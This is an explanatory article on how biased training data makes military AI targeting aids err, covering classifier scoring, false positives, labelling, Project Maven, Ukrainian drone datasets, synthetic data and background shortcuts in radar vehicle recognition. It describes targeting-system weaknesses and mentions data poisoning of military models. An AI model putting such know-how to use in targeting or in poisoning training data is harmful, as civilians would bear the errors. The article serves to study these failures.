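# Biased training data in military AI: why errors go undetected and what they mean for lethal autonomous weapons

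## What biased data, unexpected outputs and autonomous weapons mean

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work ranging from logistics to the choice of targets. Much of it uses machine learning, in which developers use a fitting procedure to find a pattern in a large number of examples, called training data, instead of writing the rules by hand. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the conditions, people or objects that the finished system will encounter. It can lead to outputs that users had no reason to expect. Such an output may delay a delivery if the system handles logistics, but in targeting it may lead to an attack on people whom international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) protects.

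### How a picture becomes a target

The basic tool is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. For example, one might search drone pictures for mobile missile launchers, which are large trucks with a launch tube on the back.

Training starts with labelled examples. An analyst looks at a picture of a truck in a desert camp, draws a box around the truck and labels it "launcher". Other pictures are labelled "other vehicle". The work is dull and there is a lot of it. Project Maven, the best-known American programme of this kind, began in 2017 as an effort to label drone imagery, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

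The next step is to fit the model, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model takes in the desert picture as a grid of brightness values and returns a score *s* between 0 and 1. The weights start out random, so the desert truck might score 0.3 at first. The fitting procedure then calculates a penalty for that score, commonly −ln(*s*) when the label is "launcher" and −ln(1 − *s*) when it is not. A true launcher therefore gets a penalty of 1.20 at a score of 0.3, but only 0.22 at 0.8. The procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, takes the next picture, and goes through the whole collection many times. It never uses a definition of a launcher, so the model can learn to rely on any feature that lowers the penalty, whether that is the launch tube or the sand under the wheels.

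Months later, a drone sends back a new picture of a truck with a long covered load parked beside a road. The model, whose weights no longer change, gives the picture a score of 0.83.

A score is not yet a decision. Somebody has to choose a threshold above which the system flags a vehicle. At a threshold of 0.7 the roadside truck becomes a possible target, and at 0.9 it stays an ordinary truck. In the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of Project Maven, users see the result as a yellow box around an object in live satellite or drone video, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

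### Counting the errors

Suppose the monitored region contains 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, and the imaginary classifier assesses every vehicle with a threshold of 0.7.

| | Launcher | Other vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 198 ordinary vehicles that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 10 launchers it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly targets, here 90 out of 288, or 31%. Yet the classifier was right about 9,792 of the 10,000 vehicles, so a developer could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate.

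The gap arises because launchers are rare. The classifier catches 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On a test collection of 5,000 launchers and 5,000 other vehicles, those rates would produce 4,500 correct flags and 100 false ones, a precision of 98%. So precision can fall sharply between test and use even if the model performs just as well on each kind of vehicle.

With the threshold raised to 0.9, the classifier might flag 86 launchers and 99 other vehicles. Precision would rise to 46%, but the classifier would miss four more launchers. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and choosing between them is more a military and legal judgment than a technical one.

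A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the vehicles it scores at about 0.8 are launchers. Calibration can also be lost between testing and use. Suppose the roadside truck's score of 0.83 was a sound probability on the test collection, where half the vehicles were launchers. That gives odds of 0.83 to 0.17, or 4.9 to 1. In the region under watch, other vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to 1, so the odds drop by a factor of 99, to about 0.05 to 1. The true chance that this truck is a launcher is just under 5%, but the analyst still sees 0.83. Even this calculation assumes that launchers and ordinary trucks look the same in both places, which is optimistic.

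The harm an error does depends on what the classifier is for. A missed launcher is a military problem, but some programs search for civilians near a planned strike, where a false negative means the planners leave a person out of their estimate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* makes this point with the example of a system that fails to detect people in wheelchairs because its training pictures contained none.

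### Two meanings of bias

Engineers and diplomats often mean different things by "bias". The SIPRI paper *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) distinguishes a neutral sense from a value-laden one. In the neutral sense, bias is any skew in a system towards some characteristic, environment or behaviour. A self-driving car trained on London data, for example, will drive better in London than elsewhere. The skew may even be intended, as in the paper's example of a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank. In the value-laden sense, bias is unfair treatment of groups of people, often by gender, age or ethnicity. States that raise bias in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons mostly mean unfairness, and the paper uses that sense in its legal analysis.

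Statistical skew and unfairness often coincide. A targeting aid is both skewed and unfair if incomplete training data makes it recognise light-skinned civilians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. But data can also be skewed without being unfair. If every launcher in the training pictures stood on sand, the classifier may fail in snow, without necessarily harming one social group more than another. Unfairness can also arise from data that is statistically complete. If a dataset accurately records whom soldiers used to suspect, a model trained on it will reproduce that pattern of suspicion.

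The two kinds of bias need different remedies. An audit that compares error rates between ethnic groups will not find the snow problem, and collecting more records of the same kind will not remove the suspicion. "Dataset bias" is the statistical term, and it includes social bias only when the skew affects people.

### Training data and operational data

A second distinction, between training data and operational data, determines which incidents are evidence about training. Training data shapes the model's weights once, before the system is used. Operational data is the information the finished system works on, such as live images, intercepted signals and lists of known sites. If a target record still describes a building as a barracks years after it became something else, even a perfect model will pass the mistake on, and retraining will not help.

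A rough way to tell whether an error came from the operational data or the model is to correct the inputs and run the same model again. If the output is then right, the operational data was at fault; if it is still wrong, the fault is in the model, and perhaps in its training data. By this test, the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 looks like a failure of operational data. Both Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* trace it to outdated or faulty records, though neither treats the matter as settled. The two kinds of data can overlap over time, because armies can use the images and records of one campaign to train the next version of a model.

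### What counts as an unexpected output

An output is unexpected when it falls outside what the users had been led to anticipate, so not every error is unexpected. If the intelligence staff know that about two flags in three will be false, as in the table, they can plan for the false alarms.

The clearest case is a wrong answer with high confidence. For example, a system identifies a crane truck with its boom lowered as a launcher, with a confidence score of 0.97, and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from real launchers with the same score.

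A correct output can also be unexpected if the reason for it is wrong. For example, the classifier may correctly flag a launcher, but only because of the concrete pad under it, since most launchers in the training pictures stood on such pads. This is shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not define it. It is hard to catch because every test picture of a launcher on a pad counts as a success. The error appears only when a launcher is parked on grass or a milk tanker is parked on concrete.

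Finally, some behaviour never appears in testing. Suppose the software tracks a flagged launcher across video frames. The launcher passes under a bridge, a bus comes out on the other side, and the software now flags the bus. The testers had used still pictures, so their tests could not show this error. Dataset bias can produce all of these unexpected outputs, but so can programming mistakes, sensor faults or an enemy's decoys, so an odd output alone does not prove that the training data was at fault.

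### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to decide on. A lethal autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Either could use the same launcher classifier. With the threshold at 0.7, analysts using a decision-support system would have to check the 288 flags in the table. An autonomous weapon with the same threshold and enough ammunition would carry out 288 attacks, 198 of them on the wrong vehicle. SIPRI describes the risk from the weapon as direct, because a false identification can be immediately lethal, and the risk from decision support as indirect, because harm follows only if people act on the output.

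A weapon can be autonomous in this sense without machine learning. Israel's Harpy, a drone in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at radar transmitters whose signals match a stored list, so its errors have little to do with training data. Dataset bias becomes a problem when a trained model selects the targets, most obviously in drones that recognise them by camera.

Maven is officially a decision-support system. Palantir, the American company that builds it, says its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, Free Malaysia Today reports. That fits the definition of decision support, but it leaves open how much the human actually decides. CSIS describes public demonstrations in which a user selects an object the AI has detected, compares the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and orders the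 strike, all in one interface. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that advanced AI tools can turn work that once took hours or days into seconds, RTÉ reported in March 2026. A person who approves a target in seconds still formally makes the decision, but whether that person can catch a false positive is an empirical question.

The distinction between the categories also matters in contracts. Anthropic, whose language model Claude has run inside Maven, refused in 2026 to drop terms that barred Claude's use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, according to CSIS.

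### The levels an error passes through

At least six groups of people are involved between the desert photograph and a strike. A data supplier, which may be an intelligence agency or a contractor, collects the pictures and has them labelled. A developer trains the model and usually proposes the threshold. A tester runs the model on pictures that were not used in training and reports the error rates. Intelligence staff use it on live imagery, check what it flags and build the target file. A commander approves targets and sets the pace of work. An operator releases the weapon. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced computer-vision models for Maven, Palantir integrates the software, and analysts review the labels the AI assigns.

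Each group tends to pass less information to the next. The supplier may know that all the launcher pictures came from one desert. The developer may know it too, if the file notes survived. The tester receives a finished model and, quite possibly, more pictures from the same desert. The analyst sees a yellow box, the commander sees a line on a list, and the operator sees a set of coordinates. With an autonomous weapon, the commander approves an area and a type of target in advance, the operator switches the weapon on, and no analyst checks the individual target.

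### What is in use in late 2026

The Maven Smart System is the largest targeting aid about which much is public. It combines satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted communications and intelligence reports in one map. CSIS lists the joint staff, the regional commands and some NATO allies among its users. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American combatant command had it by March 2026. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September.

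Maven is also on its way to becoming permanent. In a letter of 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a "programme of record", a formally approved acquisition programme in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September. Harper, writing eight days before that deadline, still described the change as an instruction, not as completed. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing strikes.

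The war with Iran has been Maven's largest test. Klare cites a White House count from 8 April of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, linked that total to Maven, which he said the operation had "leveraged" to conduct its strikes.

Brian Hudson's opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) gives a higher number. It states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes and links the figure to the Reuters report of 20 March. But the Reuters report mentions only "thousands of targeted strikes" and was published three weeks into the war, too early for such a total. The officials' figure of 13,000 is better supported, but it still leaves the role of AI unclear, since "leveraged" could cover anything from a model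 first spotting a target to an officer looking one up on a map.

The number of targets also does not measure their quality. According to Steven Feldstein, a former American official cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. That aim favours a low threshold, which produces more false positives. The number of false positives in Iran is not public. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war (Al-Monitor, 2026), and the officials who give the number of targets struck have not given a precision figure.

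## How military datasets become distorted

Decisions about where a drone flies, which recordings to keep, whom to pay for labelling and when to discard old images determine what a model can learn. Few of the people who make these decisions are thinking about machine learning, and each decision can make the dataset less representative of the place where an army will use the model.

### Society, development and use

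Blanchard and Bruun sort the sources of bias in military AI into three groups. Bias in society consists of inequalities and habits that predate the system. Bias in data processing and algorithm development comes from how people choose to label the data, design the model and measure its success. Bias in use appears when the system's conditions or users differ from those its developers anticipated.

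They regard society as the ultimate source of bias because it influences every later stage, starting with the choice of which systems to build and against whom. In one of their examples, developers treat Western building styles, such as those of churches, as typical of all civilian buildings, but the software has to identify protected sites outside the West. Deleting sensitive details from the records may not help, because a model can rely on related patterns that its developers would never notice, much as a postcode can stand in for income.

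During development, programmers may emphasise some kinds of behaviour over others, which skews the system's picture of how civilians move. Bias can also enter at this stage when age or gender is used as a proxy for combatant status. As an example of bias in use, Blanchard and Bruun describe a threat-detection tool trained on rural data that becomes inaccurate in a city. A system that keeps learning after delivery may also adopt an individual user's preferences.

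One defect can belong to all three groups. The launcher pictures come from a single desert because a government chose to fight there, the developer did not look for pictures from elsewhere, and the defect causes no harm until a commander uses the model somewhere with snow. The scheme is most useful for working out who could have intervened and when.

### What the cameras recorded

Project Maven's first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, told The Wire China that it started with places like Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan because American forces were in combat there, so that was where the drones were flying.

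In December 2017 the team delivered its software to special forces in Somalia and to the campaign in Iraq and Syria. The first product analysed video from the ScanEagle, a reconnaissance drone, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. According to Lawfare, the operators in Somalia initially found the software useless and disconnected it.

Such footage presumably shows mostly dry ground and opponents who travel on foot or in light vehicles. It cannot have included many tanks or any snow, and Maven's models later performed poorly over Philippine jungle and in the Ukrainian winter. The footage also reflects what the American military already suspected, because operators point cameras at people and places they think are worth watching.

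Labellers then saw only a small fraction of the video. At 25 frames a second, a thousand hours contains 90 million frames. According to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, people had labelled 150,000 images for Maven's first training sets by December 2017, and a million were expected by the following month. Choosing those images was a second round of selection, and whoever did it probably preferred frames in which something was clearly visible.

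Camera height can also skew a dataset. In *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Deng (2023) points out that a drone at high altitude only collects pictures from high angles, which may be largely irrelevant to a drone that flies low.

Some recordings never reach a dataset. When the Maven team tried to build an algorithm for finding submarines, it discovered that the navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission, according to a review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). The navy resisted for a while before supplying the data. The team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from other sources, including port cameras, buoys and destroyers.

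### Who labels the pictures, and by what rule

Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Manson told The Wire China that their work was inconsistent and that some got so fed up they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried several companies, with mixed results.

Labelling has since become big business. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Much of Maven depends on that work, but Manson says problems with labelling persist. In a 2020 survey that Deng cites, only 32% of American defence civilians and 13% of active-duty personnel thought their agency had the systems to label data effectively. The survey is old and measures only opinion,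 but confidence was lower among active-duty personnel, who are closer to operations.

When the target is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can fill much of its category with other objects. In the earlier table, 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers. If labellers recognise 95% of the launchers and mistake 1% of the other vehicles for launchers, the "launcher" category will contain 95 launchers and 99 other vehicles. About half of the category is then wrong, even though the labellers were right about 99% of the time. Training treats every label as correct, so it will penalise the model for giving a low launcher score to a milk tanker mislabelled as a launcher.

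Even careful labellers need a rule for deciding whether a tank without its turret still counts as a tank. Manson said that Maven's algorithms in Ukraine could not tell such wrecks from working tanks, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. Labelling may not have caused that failure, but a model cannot learn the difference from a dataset that labels both as "tank".

### Rare equipment and old pictures

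Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. With enough money, a developer can collect that many images of a common truck. But for a launcher that the enemy has shown at only one parade, there may be just 50, all of a clean vehicle on asphalt in daylight. If the other 9,950 launcher images in the dataset show an older type, a model can miss the new one every time and still detect 99.5% of the launchers.

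Collecting more data helps, up to a point. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it eventually demonstrated to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, that its software could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson has learned that accuracy remains disappointing despite the enormous amount of data. Some of the video comes from boats with a single camera, where one drop of spray can interrupt the tracking. On those boats, adding a second lens may help more than collecting many more images.

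Records also go out of date. Armies repaint their vehicles, add armour and change how they hide. The Maven team had several years of older drone video available at the start, but it sat in cupboards and did not work with current systems. Deng describes the same problem across American defence: by the time analysts obtain the right dataset, it is often obsolete. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Maven's staff had to collect new satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and send them to the software vendors for retraining. Detection improved, but the retraining took time in the opening phase of a war, when there was least of it. (An outdated target list, like the one that several accounts connect with the school strike in Minab, is the same problem in operational data.)

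### What disappears in compression and merging

Developers often shrink images to save storage and computing time. In an image where each pixel covers half a metre, a launcher 12 metres long is 24 pixels long, and its one-metre-wide tube is two pixels wide. Shrinking the image to a quarter of its original width and height leaves the launcher six pixels long and the tube half a pixel wide, which is effectively invisible. The label is still "launcher". Shortcut learning starts here, because little in the vehicle itself now justifies the label and training can reduce the model's error only by using the surroundings.

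Merging two sound datasets can introduce a distortion that neither had. If the launchers come mainly from infrared drone video and the ordinary trucks from daylight satellite pictures, the easiest way for a model to separate them is by sensor. It will do this almost perfectly without learning what a launcher looks like. Labelling rules can also conflict. If one agency labels a pickup truck with a machine gun "military vehicle" and another labels it "light truck", the merged set contains both labels for the same kind of vehicle. When three analysts split two to one on a label, the final file usually keeps the majority label and omits the disagreement.

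Cleaning a dataset can also distort it. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), from the Canadian think tank CIGI, includes removing data that is irrelevant to the purpose in its definition of cleaning. Someone has to judge what is irrelevant. If a technician deletes every blurred frame, the model is trained on clearer images than it would receive at the front line.

### Ukraine's battlefield footage

The war in Ukraine has produced datasets with far more heavy equipment. Avengers Labs, a government platform for training AI models, has 5 million annotated frames, mostly from the army's DELTA combat system, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones. The data comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to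 the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*.

More than 100 Ukrainian companies also use a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, according to the ministry's announcement *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The platform's images of aerial targets cover different weather, times of day and sensors, so its organisers have at least considered variety.

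The number of frames exaggerates that variety, and the number of flights is a better measure of it. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, spoke in March 2026 of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). If 5 million frames came from 50,000 flights, each flight would supply 100 on average, many of them showing the same field in the same light and perhaps the same tank. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of observations per cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so 5 million frames hold about as much information as 99,000 independent ones. This is only a rough guide to training, because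 the formula is meant for estimating averages and the value of ρ is a guess.

The ministry lists only military categories. Civilians and their cars may well appear in the frames, but many people have fled the front, and a model cannot learn to tell a soldier from a farmer if its training data contains few farmers. This matters because the ministry's intended uses include a drone that enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts on it.

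The ministry also says that a system trained on the data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, but it doesn't give a false positive rate. The 70% figure is hard to interpret because nobody has a complete list of the targets in a video, so the ministry can only count those that someone eventually found.

Ukraine is opening access to its dataset under conditions. Ukrainian firms need a licence and must have no ties to Russia. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Britain is the first foreign government to get access and has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. The companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. Ukraine has good reason to anonymise the data and delay its release, since this protects its soldiers, but the delay also means that foreign developers train on data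 from earlier in the war. If anonymising removes places and dates, they will also struggle to check whether, for example, half the frames came from one winter.

A British pilot project that uses Ukrainian battlefield data turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. Its first task is to protect a British defence site from protesters and from hostile actors gathering intelligence. Protesters have little in common with a Russian assault group, so this is the kind of change in setting that Blanchard and Bruun warn about. Only tests at the British site can show whether the change reduces accuracy.

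Enabled Intelligence offers for sale more than half a million hours of labelled drone video from Ukraine to approved users there, in the United States and in other NATO countries. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop that the footage includes "every weather condition, every terrain type", which overstates its range, since Ukraine has no jungle. Kant did not disclose where the footage came from, and buyers who don't know the source cannot tell which units, sectors or seasons dominate it.

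### Matching the battlefield to the training data

Even with a good training dataset, an autonomous system depends on the data its own sensors collect. In *Known Unknowns*, a UNIDIR report, Holland Michel (2021) argues that such a system performs as desired only if the data it collects is complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data its developers used to build and test it. When UNIDIR (2021) released the report, it made clear that these requirements apply to operational data, which the system gathers from its environment, although they are easy to mistake for requirements for training data.

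In the example of the truck beside the road, the data is incomplete if smoke hides the truck's rear half, irrelevant if the camera is covering the next road, and inaccurate if a worn sensor reports the wrong position. Alignment, by contrast, concerns the relation between two datasets. A sharp, complete picture of the truck in snow is misaligned with the training data if every training picture showed sand, even though neither dataset is flawed on its own.

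Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* quotes Holland Michel, who expects such mismatches to continue because the battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample used in development. The resulting failures are "known unknowns", meaning that users know the system will fail at some point but cannot know how. The article gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people. If that never happened in testing, soldiers have no reason to look out for it.

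The argument is convincing for radiators but too pessimistic about snow, since anyone who knew that all the pictures came from a desert could have predicted that failure. A proper record of where a dataset came from would turn at least some of the unknowns into risks that a commander can plan for.

### Synthetic data

Developers who lack real images can also use synthetic data, which a computer generates, usually to reproduce the properties of a real dataset. Deng (2023) described its use in international security as mostly experimental. Mantellassi (2024), in *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, found that armed forces were increasingly using it to train models for identification, targeting and planning.

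One method is simulation, in which a designer puts a three-dimensional model of a launcher on a virtual road and sets the weather, the position of the sun and the height of the camera, and a program generates the image. Because the program already has the launcher's position, it can also label the launcher automatically. Changing sand to snow takes a few clicks. In agent-based simulation, virtual people and vehicles follow rules and react to one another, which can produce scenes that cameras rarely record. Deng gives the example of people standing on their roofs to escape a flood, whom a rescue drone should recognise.

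Another method learns from real pictures. A generative adversarial network consists of two models that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures. The discriminator receives real and generated pictures and estimates the probability *d* that each one is real. Its penalty follows the same formula as the launcher classifier's, with "real" and "generated" as the two labels. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise *d* for its own pictures. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can no longer distinguish real pictures from generated ones. Diffusion models have largely replaced these networks. They learn to remove noise added to real pictures and can then produce new pictures from noise.

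Both approaches can pass on old distortions. If every launcher in the real images stands on sand, the discriminator can reject a launcher in snow as fake, so the generator learns to avoid snow. The synthetic images then have the same gap they were meant to fill. Mantellassi warns that synthetic data can perpetuate and even reinterpret the biases of its source, and that models trained repeatedly on the output of their earlier versions can drift away from the original data and deteriorate drastically.

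A simulator can produce images that the real data lack, but those images reflect its designer's assumptions. Deng notes that rules written by people carry those people's biases, conscious or not, and that the full physics of the real world is difficult to simulate. If a designer assumes that only armies drive in convoys, the model will learn the same assumption and classify a funeral procession as a column of troops. Combining real and synthetic images can also cause errors. If all the launchers in a mixed dataset are synthetic and all the other vehicles are real, the classifier may learn to recognise computer graphics instead of launchers.

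Synthetic data can still outperform real data. In an experiment that Deng describes, the researcher Kannan generated a synthetic version of a set of air-quality readings and trained one model on each version. The model trained on synthetic data predicted the four target quantities better. Kannan attributes this to gaps in the real data, left by a failed sensor at one station, which the synthetic data filled. The result is encouraging for gaps of this kind, but air-quality readings are numbers, and missing values can often be estimated from the rest. Nobody has an equally good basis for guessing what an unfamiliar launcher looks like in fog. For images, models trained on synthetic and real data have to be compared on real pictures from the place where the system will be used.

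An adversary can also distort data deliberately, by corrupting the training data (data poisoning) or by deceiving the sensors of a system in use. Both Mantellassi and CIGI count poisoning among the risks for military AI. Sabotage in a dataset may look just like an ordinary labelling mistake, which is another reason to be wary of footage from an undisclosed source.

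## Why image recognition fails outside its training conditions

A classifier trained on pictures from one desert may work well there for years, but whether it works anywhere else depends on which features of the pictures it relies on. If every launcher an army ever encounters stands on sand, a model that has learned to detect sand instead of launchers will still find them. This kind of shortcut learning causes errors under distribution shift, when the data a model processes in use differs from its training data.

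### A classifier that goes by the ground

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 pictures, 500 show launchers and 500 show other vehicles. Of these, 475 launchers stand on sand and 475 other vehicles stand on grass. A model that ignores the vehicle and answers "launcher" for sand and "other vehicle" for grass would get 950 pictures (95%) right. It would also score about 95% on test pictures from the same collection.

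Then the army moves to a region where launchers and other vehicles are both as likely to stand on sand as on grass. The rule now gets half of the launchers and half of the other vehicles right, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss. If the enemy hides launchers on grass while civilians drive on sand, its accuracy falls below 50%.

Training can lead a model to rely on the ground even when there is a launch tube in the picture, because the tube is hard to make out in small, blurred pictures. Suppose the shape of the vehicle points to the right answer only 80% of the time. With the logarithmic penalty described earlier, a model that uses only the shape has an average penalty of 0.50 per picture, and one that uses only the background has 0.20. Training favours a model that combines the two, which has an average penalty of 0.16 if the two clues err independently.

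The combined model always gives the answer that the background suggests. Sand makes the odds 19 to 1 that the vehicle is a launcher, and a launcher-like shape makes them 4 to 1. If both clues point to the same answer, the odds multiply to 76 to 1, a score of 0.99. If they conflict, the odds are 19 to 4 in favour of whatever the background suggests, a score of 0.83. The vehicle's shape therefore changes the model's confidence but never its answer, and in the new region the combined model is right 50% of the time, just like the crude one. A model that used only the shape would have been right 80% of the time in both places.

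A shift in conditions can also cause errors when the model hasn't learned a shortcut. Snow on a launcher's roof or a steeper downward camera angle changes how the vehicle itself looks.

### Radar pictures with the vehicle removed

The best-documented military example comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition mainly on MSTAR, a dataset from a programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its public part covers ten kinds of vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023, *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*). In the standard test, a network trains on pictures taken with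 the radar pointed down at 17 degrees, then classifies pictures of the same vehicles taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99% of these pictures correctly.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, removed the vehicles from synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images by setting the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image to zero. This left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network called ConvNeXt-Small, trained only on these frames, still classified 73.3% of the test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%.

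The grass around a vehicle should not reveal whether it is a tank or a bulldozer. All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the radar echoes. Perhaps each vehicle stood on its own patch, with different vegetation, but the details of the data collection that would settle this are not public.

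Shaya traces warnings about this weakness to 2004 and 2005, when studies by Schumacher and others cautioned against drawing conclusions about real conditions from scores on the MSTAR dataset. Researchers continued to use the dataset as their main benchmark.

A network reached 73.3% accuracy from the background alone, but this does not show that a network trained on whole pictures uses the background. Such a network might not need to, because Shaya got 98.5% from a 64-pixel square around the vehicle. In an experiment by Belloni and colleagues that Shaya cites, removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. That result is not conclusive either, because the classifier had never seen a vehicle against solid black, and the unfamiliar images could have lowered its accuracy.

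Li and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology measured reliance on the background more directly. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method adds the parts of a picture in every possible order, records how much each part raises the score for the correct class, and averages the gains. Suppose the background alone gives a score of 5, the vehicle alone 7, and both together 10. The background adds 5 if it comes first and 3 if second, an average of 4. The vehicle adds 7 or 5, an average of 6, so the background's share is 40%.

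When real MSTAR pictures were divided into vehicle, radar shadow and background, the background's share of the influence on classification ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks. In four of them, it was larger than the vehicle's share. ConvNeXt-Tiny relied most on the background but also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so anyone choosing a network by accuracy would have picked it.

Li and colleagues also found part of the cause. The ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's differs between classes, and it does so in the same way in the training and test pictures. When they rescaled the background to remove this pattern, the networks relied on it less. The larger networks still used the background, however, because the rescaling left the texture of the ground intact.

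### New scenes

A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, should have made it harder for a network to rely on shortcuts. Shaya repeated the experiment on it with an 80-pixel square, then used the dataset's official scene-change test, in which a network is trained on images of sandstone and bare soil and tested on images of a factory area, a city and woodland.

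| Test | Whole picture | Square around the vehicle | Background only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, similar scene | 99.1% | 98.5% | 73.3% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 30.8% | 6.9% | 2.5% |

In familiar scenes, a network can reach 63.3% accuracy from the background alone. Shaya tested whether the position of the blanked square could explain this by giving a network only the square's outline, and its accuracy was 5.2%.

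On held-out pictures from the training scenes, the network scored 96.8% with whole pictures and 94.7% with the square alone. In new scenes, its accuracy on whole pictures fell to 22.8%, and removing the background raised it by eight points. This is good evidence that the network uses the background when it is available, because otherwise removing it would not help. But removing the background recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy.

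The background may still account for some of what remains. The median box around a vehicle in this dataset is 45 pixels square, so more than two thirds of a typical 80-pixel square is ground. The vehicles themselves presumably account for the rest, because their echoes and shadows change with their surroundings. Shaya's experiment does not separate these two causes.

### New angles

Shaya also varied the radar's downward viewing angle, keeping the number of training pictures fixed at 230 per class. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when the gap was 30 degrees, and 26% when it was 45 degrees.

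More varied training angles did not help. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees. Replacing some of the training pictures with ones from 15 degrees lowered the score to 63.9%, because the 30-degree pictures were more useful. Shaya did not test whether variety helps when the total number of pictures can grow, which is the more usual situation for a well-funded army.

The most worrying result is that adding pictures of some vehicles from a new angle can make networks worse at recognizing other vehicles from that angle. This matters when an army has pictures of a vehicle from only one angle, such as a launcher seen at a single parade. Shaya trained networks on 30 classes with pictures at both 15 and 60 degrees and 10 classes with pictures at 15 degrees only, then tested them at 60 degrees. Accuracy on the 10 classes was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no class had training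 pictures at 60 degrees. The networks assigned 89.5% of the pictures of these 10 classes to one of the 30 better-covered classes, probably because they had learned to use the look of a 60-degree picture as a shortcut for identifying those 30, as with the sand.

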